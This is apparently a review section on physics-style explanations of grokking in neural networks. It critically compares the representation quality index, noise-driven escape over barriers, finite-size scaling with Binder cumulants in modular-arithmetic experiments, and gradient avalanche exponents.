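In the line model, some training sets have such an unbalanced average that the boundary settles outside the gap, and the test error never reaches zero. With two training examples per class, the probability of reaching zero error is 1 − (1 + 2ε)e^(−4ε). This probability rises smoothly with ε, from 20% at ε = 0.1 to 73% at ε = 0.5, with no critical value.

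### The representation quality index

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) simplifies the network differently. Its model learns ordinary, non-modular addition of the numbers 0 to 9. It gives each number i an embedding Eᵢ, adds the embeddings of the two inputs, and passes the sum to a decoder that produces the answer.

Suppose the training set contains 6 + 8 but not 5 + 9. If E₅ + E₉ equals E₆ + E₈, the decoder receives the same input for both and answers 14 both times. Liu and colleagues call such a set of four embeddings a parallelogram. The representation quality index (RQI) is the share of all possible parallelograms that the embeddings form, within a small tolerance:

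RQI = (number of parallelograms formed) / (number of parallelograms possible).

The possible ones are all cases where two different pairs of numbers have the same sum. Evenly spaced embeddings on a straight line have an RQI of 1, and random ones almost always have an RQI of 0. The index predicted the toy model's accuracy well, but computing it requires knowing the rule for addition.

Liu and colleagues replace the true loss with an effective loss that depends only on the embeddings. It is the average of |Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|² over all training pairs with equal sums, divided by the total squared size of the embeddings. This loss is bowl-shaped, with no barrier. Its gradient is linear, so each independent deviation from the ideal arrangement, a line, shrinks as e^(−λt) with its own rate λ. Two rates are always zero because shifting or stretching the whole line keeps Eᵢ + Eⱼ equal to Eₘ + Eₙ.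 The next smallest rate, λ₃, determines how long the embeddings take to form the line.

Whether λ₃ is positive depends on the training fraction. Fixing ten embeddings on a line, up to position and scale, takes eight independent equations. If the training pairs provide fewer, λ₃ is zero and the embeddings can settle in many other arrangements. With 55 possible pairs, the chance of having enough equations rises steeply when around 40% of the pairs are used for training. Above that fraction, λ₃ increases with more data, so the network generalizes sooner.

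Liu and colleagues call this a phase transition. For any one training set the outcome is all or nothing, because the equations either determine the line or do not. The probability that a random training set determines the line changes gradually with the size of the set. They calculated this probability for only one table size, so the result cannot show whether the change becomes a jump in larger tables. The effective loss also leaves out the decoder, and its predicted training times agree only qualitatively with those of real networks.

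"Towards Understanding Grokking" divides the space of learning rates and weight decays into four phases based on how many steps a network takes to reach 90% training and validation accuracy: comprehension, grokking, memorization and confusion. Comprehension and grokking both end in generalization and differ only in speed, so the line between them is not a boundary between two equilibrium states.

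### Escape over a barrier

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, model the delay itself. They use deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row without any nonlinear step. The order parameter is the strength λ with which the network has learned one feature of the data, whose full strength is η. For L layers and weight decay β, the loss for that feature is

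½(λ − η)² + (Lβ/2) λ^(2/L).

Depth determines the type of transition. With two layers, the best λ is η − β, which falls continuously to zero as β increases to η. With three layers, the loss has two minima over a range of β, one at λ = 0 and one at a positive λ. For η = 0.8, the positive minimum exists up to β = 0.35. If β rises slowly past that value, λ drops abruptly from 0.2 to 0. If β then falls, λ stays at 0 because zero remains a minimum for every positive β, and only noise can push the network over the barrier between the two minima.

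The noise comes from training on random batches. Ersoy and Wiesner treat the learning rate divided by the batch size as an effective temperature. By the standard theory of escape over a barrier, the average waiting time τ should then follow

ln τ = constant + C × (batch size / learning rate),

where C is proportional to the height of the barrier. They tested a three-layer network on data with two features:

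- From random weights, the network learned both features in about 10 epochs.
- From weights that contained only one feature, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then learned the other abruptly.
- From weights that contained neither, it learned one after more than 7,000 epochs and both after more than 10,000.

The long delays appeared only when the experimenters deliberately started the network in a trap, so the experiments show that trapping can cause a delay but not that ordinary training leads a network into a trap. In another trapped run, with only 25 training examples, test error was higher than training error until both fell after about 1,500 epochs, when the network escaped. This network had therefore not fitted its training data before the escape, whereas in grokking a network fits its training data well before its test error falls.

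The weight decay setting is also uncertain. The main text gives β = 0.32 for the comparison above, but a figure caption gives 0.03. By Ersoy and Wiesner's equations, the losses with and without the weaker feature are equal at β = (η/2)^(4/3), or 0.295. Above that value, the state without the weaker feature, which they call a trap, has the lower loss. This contradicts their statement that having both features is the best solution at 0.32.

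They tested only some of the theory's predictions:

| Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Waiting time grows exponentially as the learning rate falls | Five learning rates, 50 seeds each; a straight line fits with R² = 0.991 |
| Waiting time grows exponentially with batch size | Not tested; batch size was always 64 |
| Features appear in stages, one at a time | Seen in the network with two features |
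| Deeper networks wait longer | Not tested |

The fit is less decisive than its R² suggests, because smaller learning rates slow down all training, with or without a barrier. If the waiting time were proportional to one over the learning rate, the same five values would give an R² of 0.91 on this plot. The exponential fits better, but changing the batch size at a fixed learning rate would be a cleaner test.

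Batch noise also can't explain grokking in the main run of Nanda and colleagues, because they computed every update from the whole training set. A noise-based explanation of that run would need another source of noise.

### Long waits without a barrier

A network can also wait a long time at a point that is already unstable. Fuming Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, describes this with a standard equation for a continuous transition:

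dx/dt = (β − β_c)x − αx³ + noise.

Here x measures how far apart a set of cluster centres, fitted to the network's activations, has moved. β measures how narrow the fitted clusters are, and α is a positive constant. x stays near zero until β exceeds a critical value, β_c. Zero then becomes unstable and x grows exponentially, but it starts so small that the growth can take a long time. In grokking runs on modular arithmetic, Fuming Yang found that β passed β_c within about 40 steps, thousands of steps before test accuracy changed. The delay was approximately proportional to the weight decay raised to the power −1.23. No run without weight decay completed the transition.

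Other proposals involve no energy barrier either. *How to explain grokking* (2024) describes a random walk among solutions with zero training loss, from narrow regions into a much larger valley. Zhang and colleagues compare grokking to the slow relaxation of glass. According to *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), they found that the number of accessible states does not collapse between memorization and generalization, which is evidence against a bottleneck.

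### Comparing the models

| Model | Main simplification | Order parameter | Variable that changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues | Infinitely many neurons and examples, at equilibrium | Overlap of one neuron with the teacher, or strength of one frequency | Noise, data or width | Jump in single neurons, corner in the network's error |
| Žunkovič and Ilievski | A linear classifier on separable data | Test error | Training time | Usually continuous; a jump if there are few distinct inputs |
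| Liu and colleagues | Embeddings only, with no decoder | RQI | Training fraction | Steep rise at one table size, type unknown |
| Ersoy and Wiesner | No nonlinear neurons | Strength of a learned feature | Weight decay | Continuous for two layers, jump for three or more |
| Fuming Yang | One direction of change near an unstable point | Separation of fitted clusters | Sharpness of the fitted clusters | Continuous, but with a long delay |

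The model of Rubin and colleagues comes closest to modular addition, and it supports a jump in what individual neurons represent. It does not show that the delay in a grokking run is the time needed to cross a barrier.

### Observations that could tell them apart

The shape of a learning curve is poor evidence, especially after averaging. Suppose each run waits in a trap for a random time, 5,500 epochs on average, and then jumps from 0% to 100% accuracy. If the chance of escape is the same in every epoch, the average accuracy over many runs is 1 − e^(−t/5,500). It reaches 17% at epoch 1,000, 60% at 5,000 and 84% at 10,000, without a plateau or a jump. Conversely, a continuous model can look abrupt because accuracy applies a threshold. These experiments would be more informative:

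| Experiment | If a barrier separates two states | If there is no barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly lower the training fraction or weight decay, then raise it again | The network switches at different values on the way down and up (hysteresis) | The two curves meet if the sweep is slow enough |
| Train many seeds near the boundary until they settle | Final values form two groups with few in between | Final values form one group that shifts gradually |
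| Measure the waiting time in many runs | Waiting times follow an exponential distribution | Waiting times usually cluster around a typical value |
| Copy a network during the plateau and continue with different random batches | The copies escape at widely different times | The copies generalize at similar times |
| Reduce the noise at a fixed learning rate | The average wait grows exponentially | The wait changes much less |

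An exponential distribution of waiting times across runs is different from an average wait that grows exponentially as noise falls. Ersoy and Wiesner tested a version of the second but report only average waiting times. If waiting times are exponentially distributed with an average of 5,500 epochs, 5% of runs should escape within about 280 epochs and another 5% should take more than 16,500. Wide scatter alone would not establish this distribution, because *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) also reports substantial variation between seeds and attributes it to networks leaving an unstable point.

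Hysteresis is hard to establish because a network that changes slowly lags behind any sweep, even without a barrier, so experimenters have to repeat the sweep at several speeds. In their ungrokking experiments, Varma and colleagues only decreased the amount of data. A full test would also increase it again and compare the switching points in the two directions after equally long training.

Waiting times can fall into two groups without two competing states. The continuous ball model of Žunkovič and Ilievski produces two peaks in the distribution of waiting times because some directions of the weights settle quickly and others slowly. The choice of threshold can also produce two groups. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), the times for 29 seeds formed two groups with a 99% threshold but only one with a 95% threshold.

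Looking for two groups of final values across seeds can also miss a real first-order transition. In the mixed phase that Rubin and colleagues describe, every large network contains nearly the same share of aligned neurons, so all seeds end with similar errors. The two groups appear among the neurons of each network, and experimenters would have to plot the neurons' overlaps to find them. Any such pattern also has to sharpen in larger systems, so Bi and colleagues test for a transition at several sizes and treat its type as a separate question.

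## Does the transition sharpen as the task grows?

Physicists test for a phase transition with finite-size scaling, in which they measure the same curve at several sizes and check whether it gets steeper as the size grows. Bi and colleagues applied this method to grokking, with the prime P as the size and the training fraction as the control parameter.

### Why one steep curve proves nothing

Suppose that in two imaginary tasks, an order parameter rises along an S-shaped curve centred on a training fraction of 0.4. In the first task, the width of the rise is proportional to 1/P, so it shrinks towards zero as P grows, and the rise is a transition. In the second, the width shrinks at first but levels off above zero, so the rise is a crossover. The table gives the range of training fractions over which each order parameter climbs from 10% to 90% of its final value.

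| P | Transition | Crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | 0.083 | 0.085 |
| 113 | 0.039 | 0.063 |
| 397 | 0.011 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.044 |

At P = 53 the two curves are almost identical, and both get steeper between 53 and 397, so sharpening over a few sizes is not enough to tell them apart. That takes a wide range of sizes, to show whether the sharpening continues.

The system also has to grow without becoming a different kind of system, as when a physicist adds more atoms to a piece of iron. Bi and colleagues enlarge the addition table and keep the network, optimizer and length of training the same. They use only prime moduli, because composite moduli contain smaller groups that a network could learn separately. They reject network width as the measure of size because changing it produces a different model of the same task. Other choices are defensible. For example, the mean-field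 theory of Rubin and colleagues, which predicts a first-order transition, takes the limit of many neurons.

### The Binder cumulant, the susceptibility and the shape of distributions

The Binder cumulant summarizes the shape of a distribution in one number. For an order parameter m,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets mean an average over samples. For iron, the samples are snapshots of the material. For grokking, they are networks trained with different random seeds. Here are five toy samples of ten networks each:

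| Final values of m | ⟨m²⟩ | ⟨m⁴⟩ | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peak at zero: −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.17 |
| One peak at three: 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 9.4 | 103 | 0.61 |
| Two peaks: five networks at 0, five at 3 | 4.5 | 40.5 | 0.33 |
| Two peaks: eight at 0, two at 3 | 1.8 | 16.2 | −0.67 |
| Two peaks: nine at 0, one at 3 | 0.9 | 8.1 | −2.33 |

If a single bell-shaped peak moves away from zero, U rises from about 0 towards 2/3. If the sample splits into two groups and only a few members have jumped, U falls below zero. A deep negative dip in U is therefore a sign of a first-order transition.

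At a continuous transition, the cumulant U has nearly the same value at every size, so the curves for different sizes cross at one point. *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) applies the cumulant to physical models. It treats a single crossing as confirmation of a continuous transition and the lack of one as a possible sign of a crossover.

Physicists usually calculate the susceptibility as the variance of the order parameter m times the number of atoms. As the system grows, the peak susceptibility levels off at a crossover but usually keeps growing as a power of the system's size at a transition.

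The third tool is a histogram of m near the boundary, which has two peaks at a first-order transition.

Negative cumulants and two-peaked histograms are signs of a first-order transition, but they can also appear at a continuous one. In *Ashkin-Teller criticality and pseudo first-order behavior in a frustrated Ising model*, Jin, Sen and Sandvik (2011) found both in the four-state Potts model, a model of magnetism whose transition is rigorously known to be continuous, using lattices with up to 256 sites on each side. The growth of the susceptibility peak differs only slightly between the two kinds of transition. In two dimensions, the peak grows as the side length to the power 2 at a first-order transition and to the power 1.75 at the continuous transitions they studied.

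### The experiment

Bi and colleagues trained two-layer transformers of width 128 for up to 40,000 steps. Their order parameter is the spectral head–tail contrast of the activations on held-out inputs:

m = log[(p₁ + … + p₅) / (p₆ + … + p₁₂₈)],

where p₁ to p₁₂₈ are the shares of the variance in each direction, from largest to smallest. If the top five directions hold 95% of the variance, m is 2.9. If they hold half, m is 0. Unlike spectral entropy, the contrast has no upper limit. For each network, Bi and colleagues averaged it over the last 40 checkpoints, which cover 1,000 steps.

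The first sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251, ten training fractions from 0.15 to 0.80, and 50 seeds for each combination, for a total of 6,500 networks. The follow-up covered six primes from 149 to 397 and 11 fractions from 0.36 to 0.46, again with 50 seeds for each combination. Only 307 and 397 were new, and the other four primes were already in the first sweep, although Bi and colleagues describe the set as six larger primes.

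| Result for addition | First sweep | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Training fraction at which the cumulant curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC difference in favour of a transition | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest cumulant, extrapolated to infinite P | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

As P increased, the contrast rose over a narrower range of training fractions. The crossings did not drift significantly with size in either sweep. Bi and colleagues conclude that grokking on this task behaves like a transition rather than a smooth crossover, but that the type of transition is unresolved.

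### How strong is the case against a crossover?

The common crossing is good evidence that networks of different sizes share a boundary, but its position is not precise to three decimal places. Bi and colleagues average only the crossings on what they call the dominant branch. An appendix gives 0.411 for the original analysis of the first sweep, while the main text gives 0.390.

The spread is smaller in the follow-up partly because its window is narrower. The follow-up could only find crossings between 0.36 and 0.46, and crossings placed uniformly at random in that window would have a standard deviation of 0.029. If the reported spread of 0.019 is a standard deviation, it is still smaller than chance would produce, but the drop from 0.057 overstates how much the crossings converge.

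For the susceptibility, Bi and colleagues fitted two curves to the height of the peak. One is a power of P, which grows forever. The other, A(1 − e^(−bP)), levels off. They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = n log(SS/n) + 2k,

where n is the number of data points, SS the sum of squared errors and k the number of free parameters. Lower is better. Both curves have two parameters, so only the errors matter. If each prime supplies one data point, the differences mean that the levelling curve had 2.4 times the squared error of the power law in the first sweep and 16 times in the follow-up.

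The power law clearly fits better than this particular curve, but the curve is a weak alternative. It is steepest at P = 0 and flattens from there, so it can grow at most 2.7-fold between P = 149 and P = 397. If the measured peak grows by more than that, the power law will usually fit better, even if the peak would level off at P = 1,000. An S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, rises and then levels off, would be a fairer comparison. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one simple alternative.

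The growing peak also may not mean that the transition sharpens. Bi and colleagues define susceptibility as the variance between seeds times the number of seeds, which is always 50, so it changes only when the variance does. Suppose half of the networks near the boundary have a low contrast and half a high one. The variance is then a quarter of the squared gap between the two values. If finished networks reach a higher contrast at larger P, the gap widens and the variance grows, even if the boundary gets no sharper. The curves for the largest primes seem to shift upward as well as steepen, so it would be worth repeating the comparison after dividing the contrast by its range at each P.

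All 50 seeds for a given prime and training fraction use the same training pairs. The fluctuations between seeds therefore come from the initial weights and the course of training, and averaging over the seeds does not remove the effect of an unusually favorable or unfavorable set of training pairs.

### Conflicting signs about the type of transition

In the first sweep, the cumulant's minimum extrapolated to about zero, which slightly favors a continuous transition. In the follow-up, the minimum was negative at the two largest primes, which suggests a first-order transition. But a first-order transition would typically produce two peaks in the histograms of the contrast across seeds, and these had a single peak at every condition near the boundary.

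These results can be compatible, because a long tail is enough to make the cumulant negative. If 49 networks have a contrast of 1 and one has a contrast of 4, U is −0.20. *The SU(N) Heisenberg model on the square lattice* (2008) reports a similar case in a quantum magnet, with slightly negative cumulants and a single peak. It concludes that the transition is almost certainly continuous, partly because the dip in the cumulant stopped deepening in larger systems.

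Bi and colleagues could have applied the same check, but their extrapolation makes it difficult because they fit a straight line against 1/P, which always gives a finite value in the limit of large P. At a first-order transition, the dip should deepen without limit, and *Hilbert Space Fragmentation and Ashkin-Teller Criticality in Fluctuation Coupled Ising Models* (2019) treats that growth as the only confirmation. Negative values at only two primes are too few to show whether the dip keeps deepening. A dip can also disappear in large enough systems, as *Parallel tempering Monte Carlo simulations of spherical fixed-connectivity model for polymerized membranes* (2015) reports for two-state and three-state Potts models, which have continuous transitions.

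A more basic problem is that the cumulant depends on where zero lies. Zero magnetization means that the atoms' moments cancel. Zero contrast only means that the top five directions hold half of the variance. Take the toy sample with eight networks at 0 and two at 3, and add a constant to every value:

| Constant added | Values | U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Eight at 0, two at 3 | −0.67 |
| 1 | Eight at 1, two at 4 | −0.08 |
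| 2 | Eight at 2, two at 5 | 0.32 |

The shape of the distribution is the same in all three rows, but the indication of first-order behaviour disappears. Bi and colleagues describe the contrast as always positive, but the formula gives a negative value whenever the top five directions account for less than half of the variance. Including more directions in the top group raises every contrast, so the choice of five affects whether U is negative.

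They also tested three directions, which gave similar results to five, and ten, which weakened the separation at large sizes. Five is still an awkward choice for this task, since each wave takes up two directions. A network that used five key frequencies with equal strength would spread its activations equally over ten directions, so its contrast would be 0 even if it generalized perfectly.

The single-peaked histograms do not rule out a first-order transition either. Such a transition produces two peaks only in a narrow range around the boundary, and that range shrinks as the system grows. At P = 397, neighbouring training fractions in the follow-up differ by about 1,576 training pairs, so the sweep could have missed that range.

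### What does the boundary separate?

Bi and colleagues locate the boundary, at about 0.4, from the contrast alone, so it is unclear whether networks stop generalizing there. In other experiments, networks generalized with much less data. *Exploring Grokking* (2024) trained a transformer on 30% of the pairs for P = 97, and it reached 100% validation accuracy after about 9,100 steps. Nanda and colleagues also used 30%, for P = 113, and some of Varma and colleagues' networks generalized fully with 12–16%. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* used 20% for P = 97 because its models generalized without the characteristic delay when trained on more data.

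The training settings probably explain part of the difference. Bi and colleagues found that the boundary of the grokking region at P = 113 moved with the strength of weight decay. Varma and colleagues found that weight decay had almost no effect on the critical amount of data when they trained for long enough. The boundary that Bi and colleagues found may therefore partly reflect which networks finish grokking within 40,000 steps.

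The fixed budget of 40,000 steps also gives larger primes fewer passes over their training data. With batches of 512 and 40% of the table, training uses each pair about 325 times at P = 397 but more than 13,000 times at P = 53. Repeating the runs for the largest primes with several times as many steps would show whether the boundary stays at 0.4.

Every point in these sweeps describes the end of a run, so even a perfectly sharp boundary would not show that test accuracy jumps during training.

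### Disagreement over whether the boundary moves

Other work predicts that larger tables need a smaller fraction of their pairs. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) found that the critical fraction falls as P increases. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) derived a rule for two-layer networks in which the critical fraction is proportional to log P / P, and reported that it fit experiments well. By this rule, the fraction should fall about fivefold between P = 53 and P = 397, but Bi and colleagues found no significant drift.

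If the boundary fell fivefold and the whole curve shrank horizontally by the same factor, the rise would become five times narrower without being any sharper relative to its position. To test for sharpening, researchers would then have to plot the order parameter against the training fraction divided by (log P)/P and check whether the rise still narrows as P grows.

*Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that kernel models without feature learning need a constant fraction of the table. This could explain the constant boundary if the transformers of Bi and colleagues were slow to leave the kernel regime. But networks that grok do learn features, so it is not obvious why the kernel models' limit would still apply to them.

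The negative cumulants could also come from networks that are becoming too narrow for the task. The width stayed at 128 while the number of possible answers grew to 397, and in the follow-up every prime was larger than the width. Bi and colleagues accept that task size and network capacity would compete if P grew far beyond their range. In a different feature-learning problem, *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that the threshold moved when the width changed. Running P = 307 and P = 397 again at a width of 256 would test this explanation directly.

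The boundary also differs between operations: in the original first-sweep analysis, it was 0.411 for addition, 0.431 for multiplication and 0.465 for subtraction. Subtraction has the same table as addition with the columns in a different order, so the gap between them must come from how the network handles its inputs. One likely reason is that addition gives the same answer when its inputs are swapped, so each training pair also helps the network learn the swapped pair.

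### Sharper timing in larger tasks

*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* is the closest thing to a replication, since it also uses the modulus as the size. But it puts training time on the horizontal axis, and asks whether different runs generalize at more nearly the same time as the task grows. Its network has 500 squaring neurons and trains on half of the table. Over 350 runs at seven moduli, the relative spread in the epoch at which test accuracy reached 50% followed

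(standard deviation) / (mean) ∝ P^(−1/ν), with ν = 1.40.

Doubling P therefore reduces the relative spread by 39%. Rescaling the time axis by the predicted power of P made the average accuracy curves for the seven moduli nearly identical.

This sharpening could happen without a phase transition. If the time to generalize depended on an average over P independent contributions, its relative spread would shrink as P^(−0.5), or as P^(−1) with P² contributions. The measured exponent, −0.71, lies between the two. The paper assumes a continuous transition and does not compare it with a crossover or a first-order transition.

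Its main argument is that a separate calculation predicts almost the same exponent, 1.44. The calculation uses renormalization, which merges neighbouring parts of a system and tracks how the couplings between the merged parts change. Neurons have no natural neighbours, so the researchers arranged them in a line with strongly coupled neurons close together, then merged them in pairs.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The calculation fits 65 measurements, but gives those at the centre a weight of 1, those at the nearest epochs 0.21 and those at the nearest weight decays 0.05. Together, the 65 points are equivalent to little more than two equally weighted ones, but the fit has three coefficients for each of its two outputs. The order parameter is the squared weight norm, which is positive on both sides of the supposed transition. The paper chose epoch 145, when test accuracy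 rose fastest, as the critical point, but the order parameter's variance across seeds peaked at epoch 118.

Both groups found that something narrows as P grows. They did not test the same boundary, so neither result confirms the other.

### Avalanches in the gradient

Two papers by a single author enlarge the network instead of the task. Ping Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, treats the gradient as if it could set off avalanches:

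1. Take the gradient of the loss, which has one entry for each of the network's N parameters.
2. Link the parameters in a random graph that has nothing to do with the network's own connections.
3. Mark every parameter whose gradient is larger in size than the 90th percentile.
4. Let each marked parameter pass 30% of its gradient to its neighbours in the graph. This may push some of them over the threshold.
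5. Repeat for up to 20 rounds, and count how many times any parameter was over the threshold. This is the avalanche size, s.
6. Do this for networks of several sizes and fit the largest avalanches to s ∝ N^D.

Wang calls the exponent D the effective dimension. If D is 1, avalanches grow in proportion to the size of the network. Gradients drawn independently from a normal distribution gave a D of 0.99 on five kinds of graph.

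The first paper reports results for small networks trained on exclusive-or, in eight sizes from 81 to 2,001 parameters, with six seeds per size. D rose from 0.90 before the network learned the task to 1.20 afterward. But the network trained on all four possible inputs, leaving no unseen data, so this was sudden learning rather than grokking.

The second paper, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026), used transformers of six sizes, from 6,635 to 115,003 parameters, on addition modulo 59, with 80% of the table for training. D crossed 1 in the opposite direction, falling from 1.12 before the onset of generalization (99% test accuracy) to 0.92 after it. For addition modulo 47, D had a similar value near the onset.

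The first paper says that its companion confirms the same signature, which is hard to reconcile with the change of direction. The second interprets both directions as attraction towards a shared critical state at D = 1. A simpler reading is that D lacks the consistent relationship with generalization that an order parameter needs.

The controls leave some doubt as well:

- **Networks that never generalized.** D stayed above 1 in these runs. But this group included other network sizes, and D is a slope across sizes, so the comparison mixes two differences.
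- **Leaving training undisturbed.** In some experiments the altered gradients fed back into training. When Wang computed the avalanches from copies instead, D changed by up to 0.14 on addition. That is more than the distance of either 1.12 or 0.92 from 1.
- **Ordinary training time.** The networks generalized at very different epochs, and D crossed 1 only after Wang aligned each run to its own onset. Without that alignment, there was no evident crossing.

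The definition of an avalanche also limits what the exponent D can mean. In the transformer experiments, the threshold is set at the 90th percentile, so a tenth of the parameters exceed it in the first round, and there are at most 20 rounds. The avalanche size must therefore lie between 0.1N and 20N. Only an exponent of 1 can hold as N grows without limit, so values such as 1.12 and 0.92 can only describe a limited range of sizes. Over the 17-fold range in the experiment, these values correspond to a rise of about 40% and a fall of about 20%, respectively, in avalanche size per parameter.

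Wang reports that D showed 100 to 200 epochs in advance which runs would generalize. But calculating D requires networks of several sizes, so it can't be used to predict whether a single run will generalize.

D is also only distantly related to what the network has learned, whereas the head–tail contrast describes the activations that produce the answers. The avalanches spread over arbitrary links, so they may reflect only how unevenly the gradient is distributed, not which parameters change together. Wang's random gradients differ from real ones in both respects, so they can't show which one matters. Shuffling the entries of a real gradient among the parameters could, because it would keep the same values but assign them to different parameters. If D still crossed 1 at the onset, the crossing would not be evidence of how the network's parameters work together.
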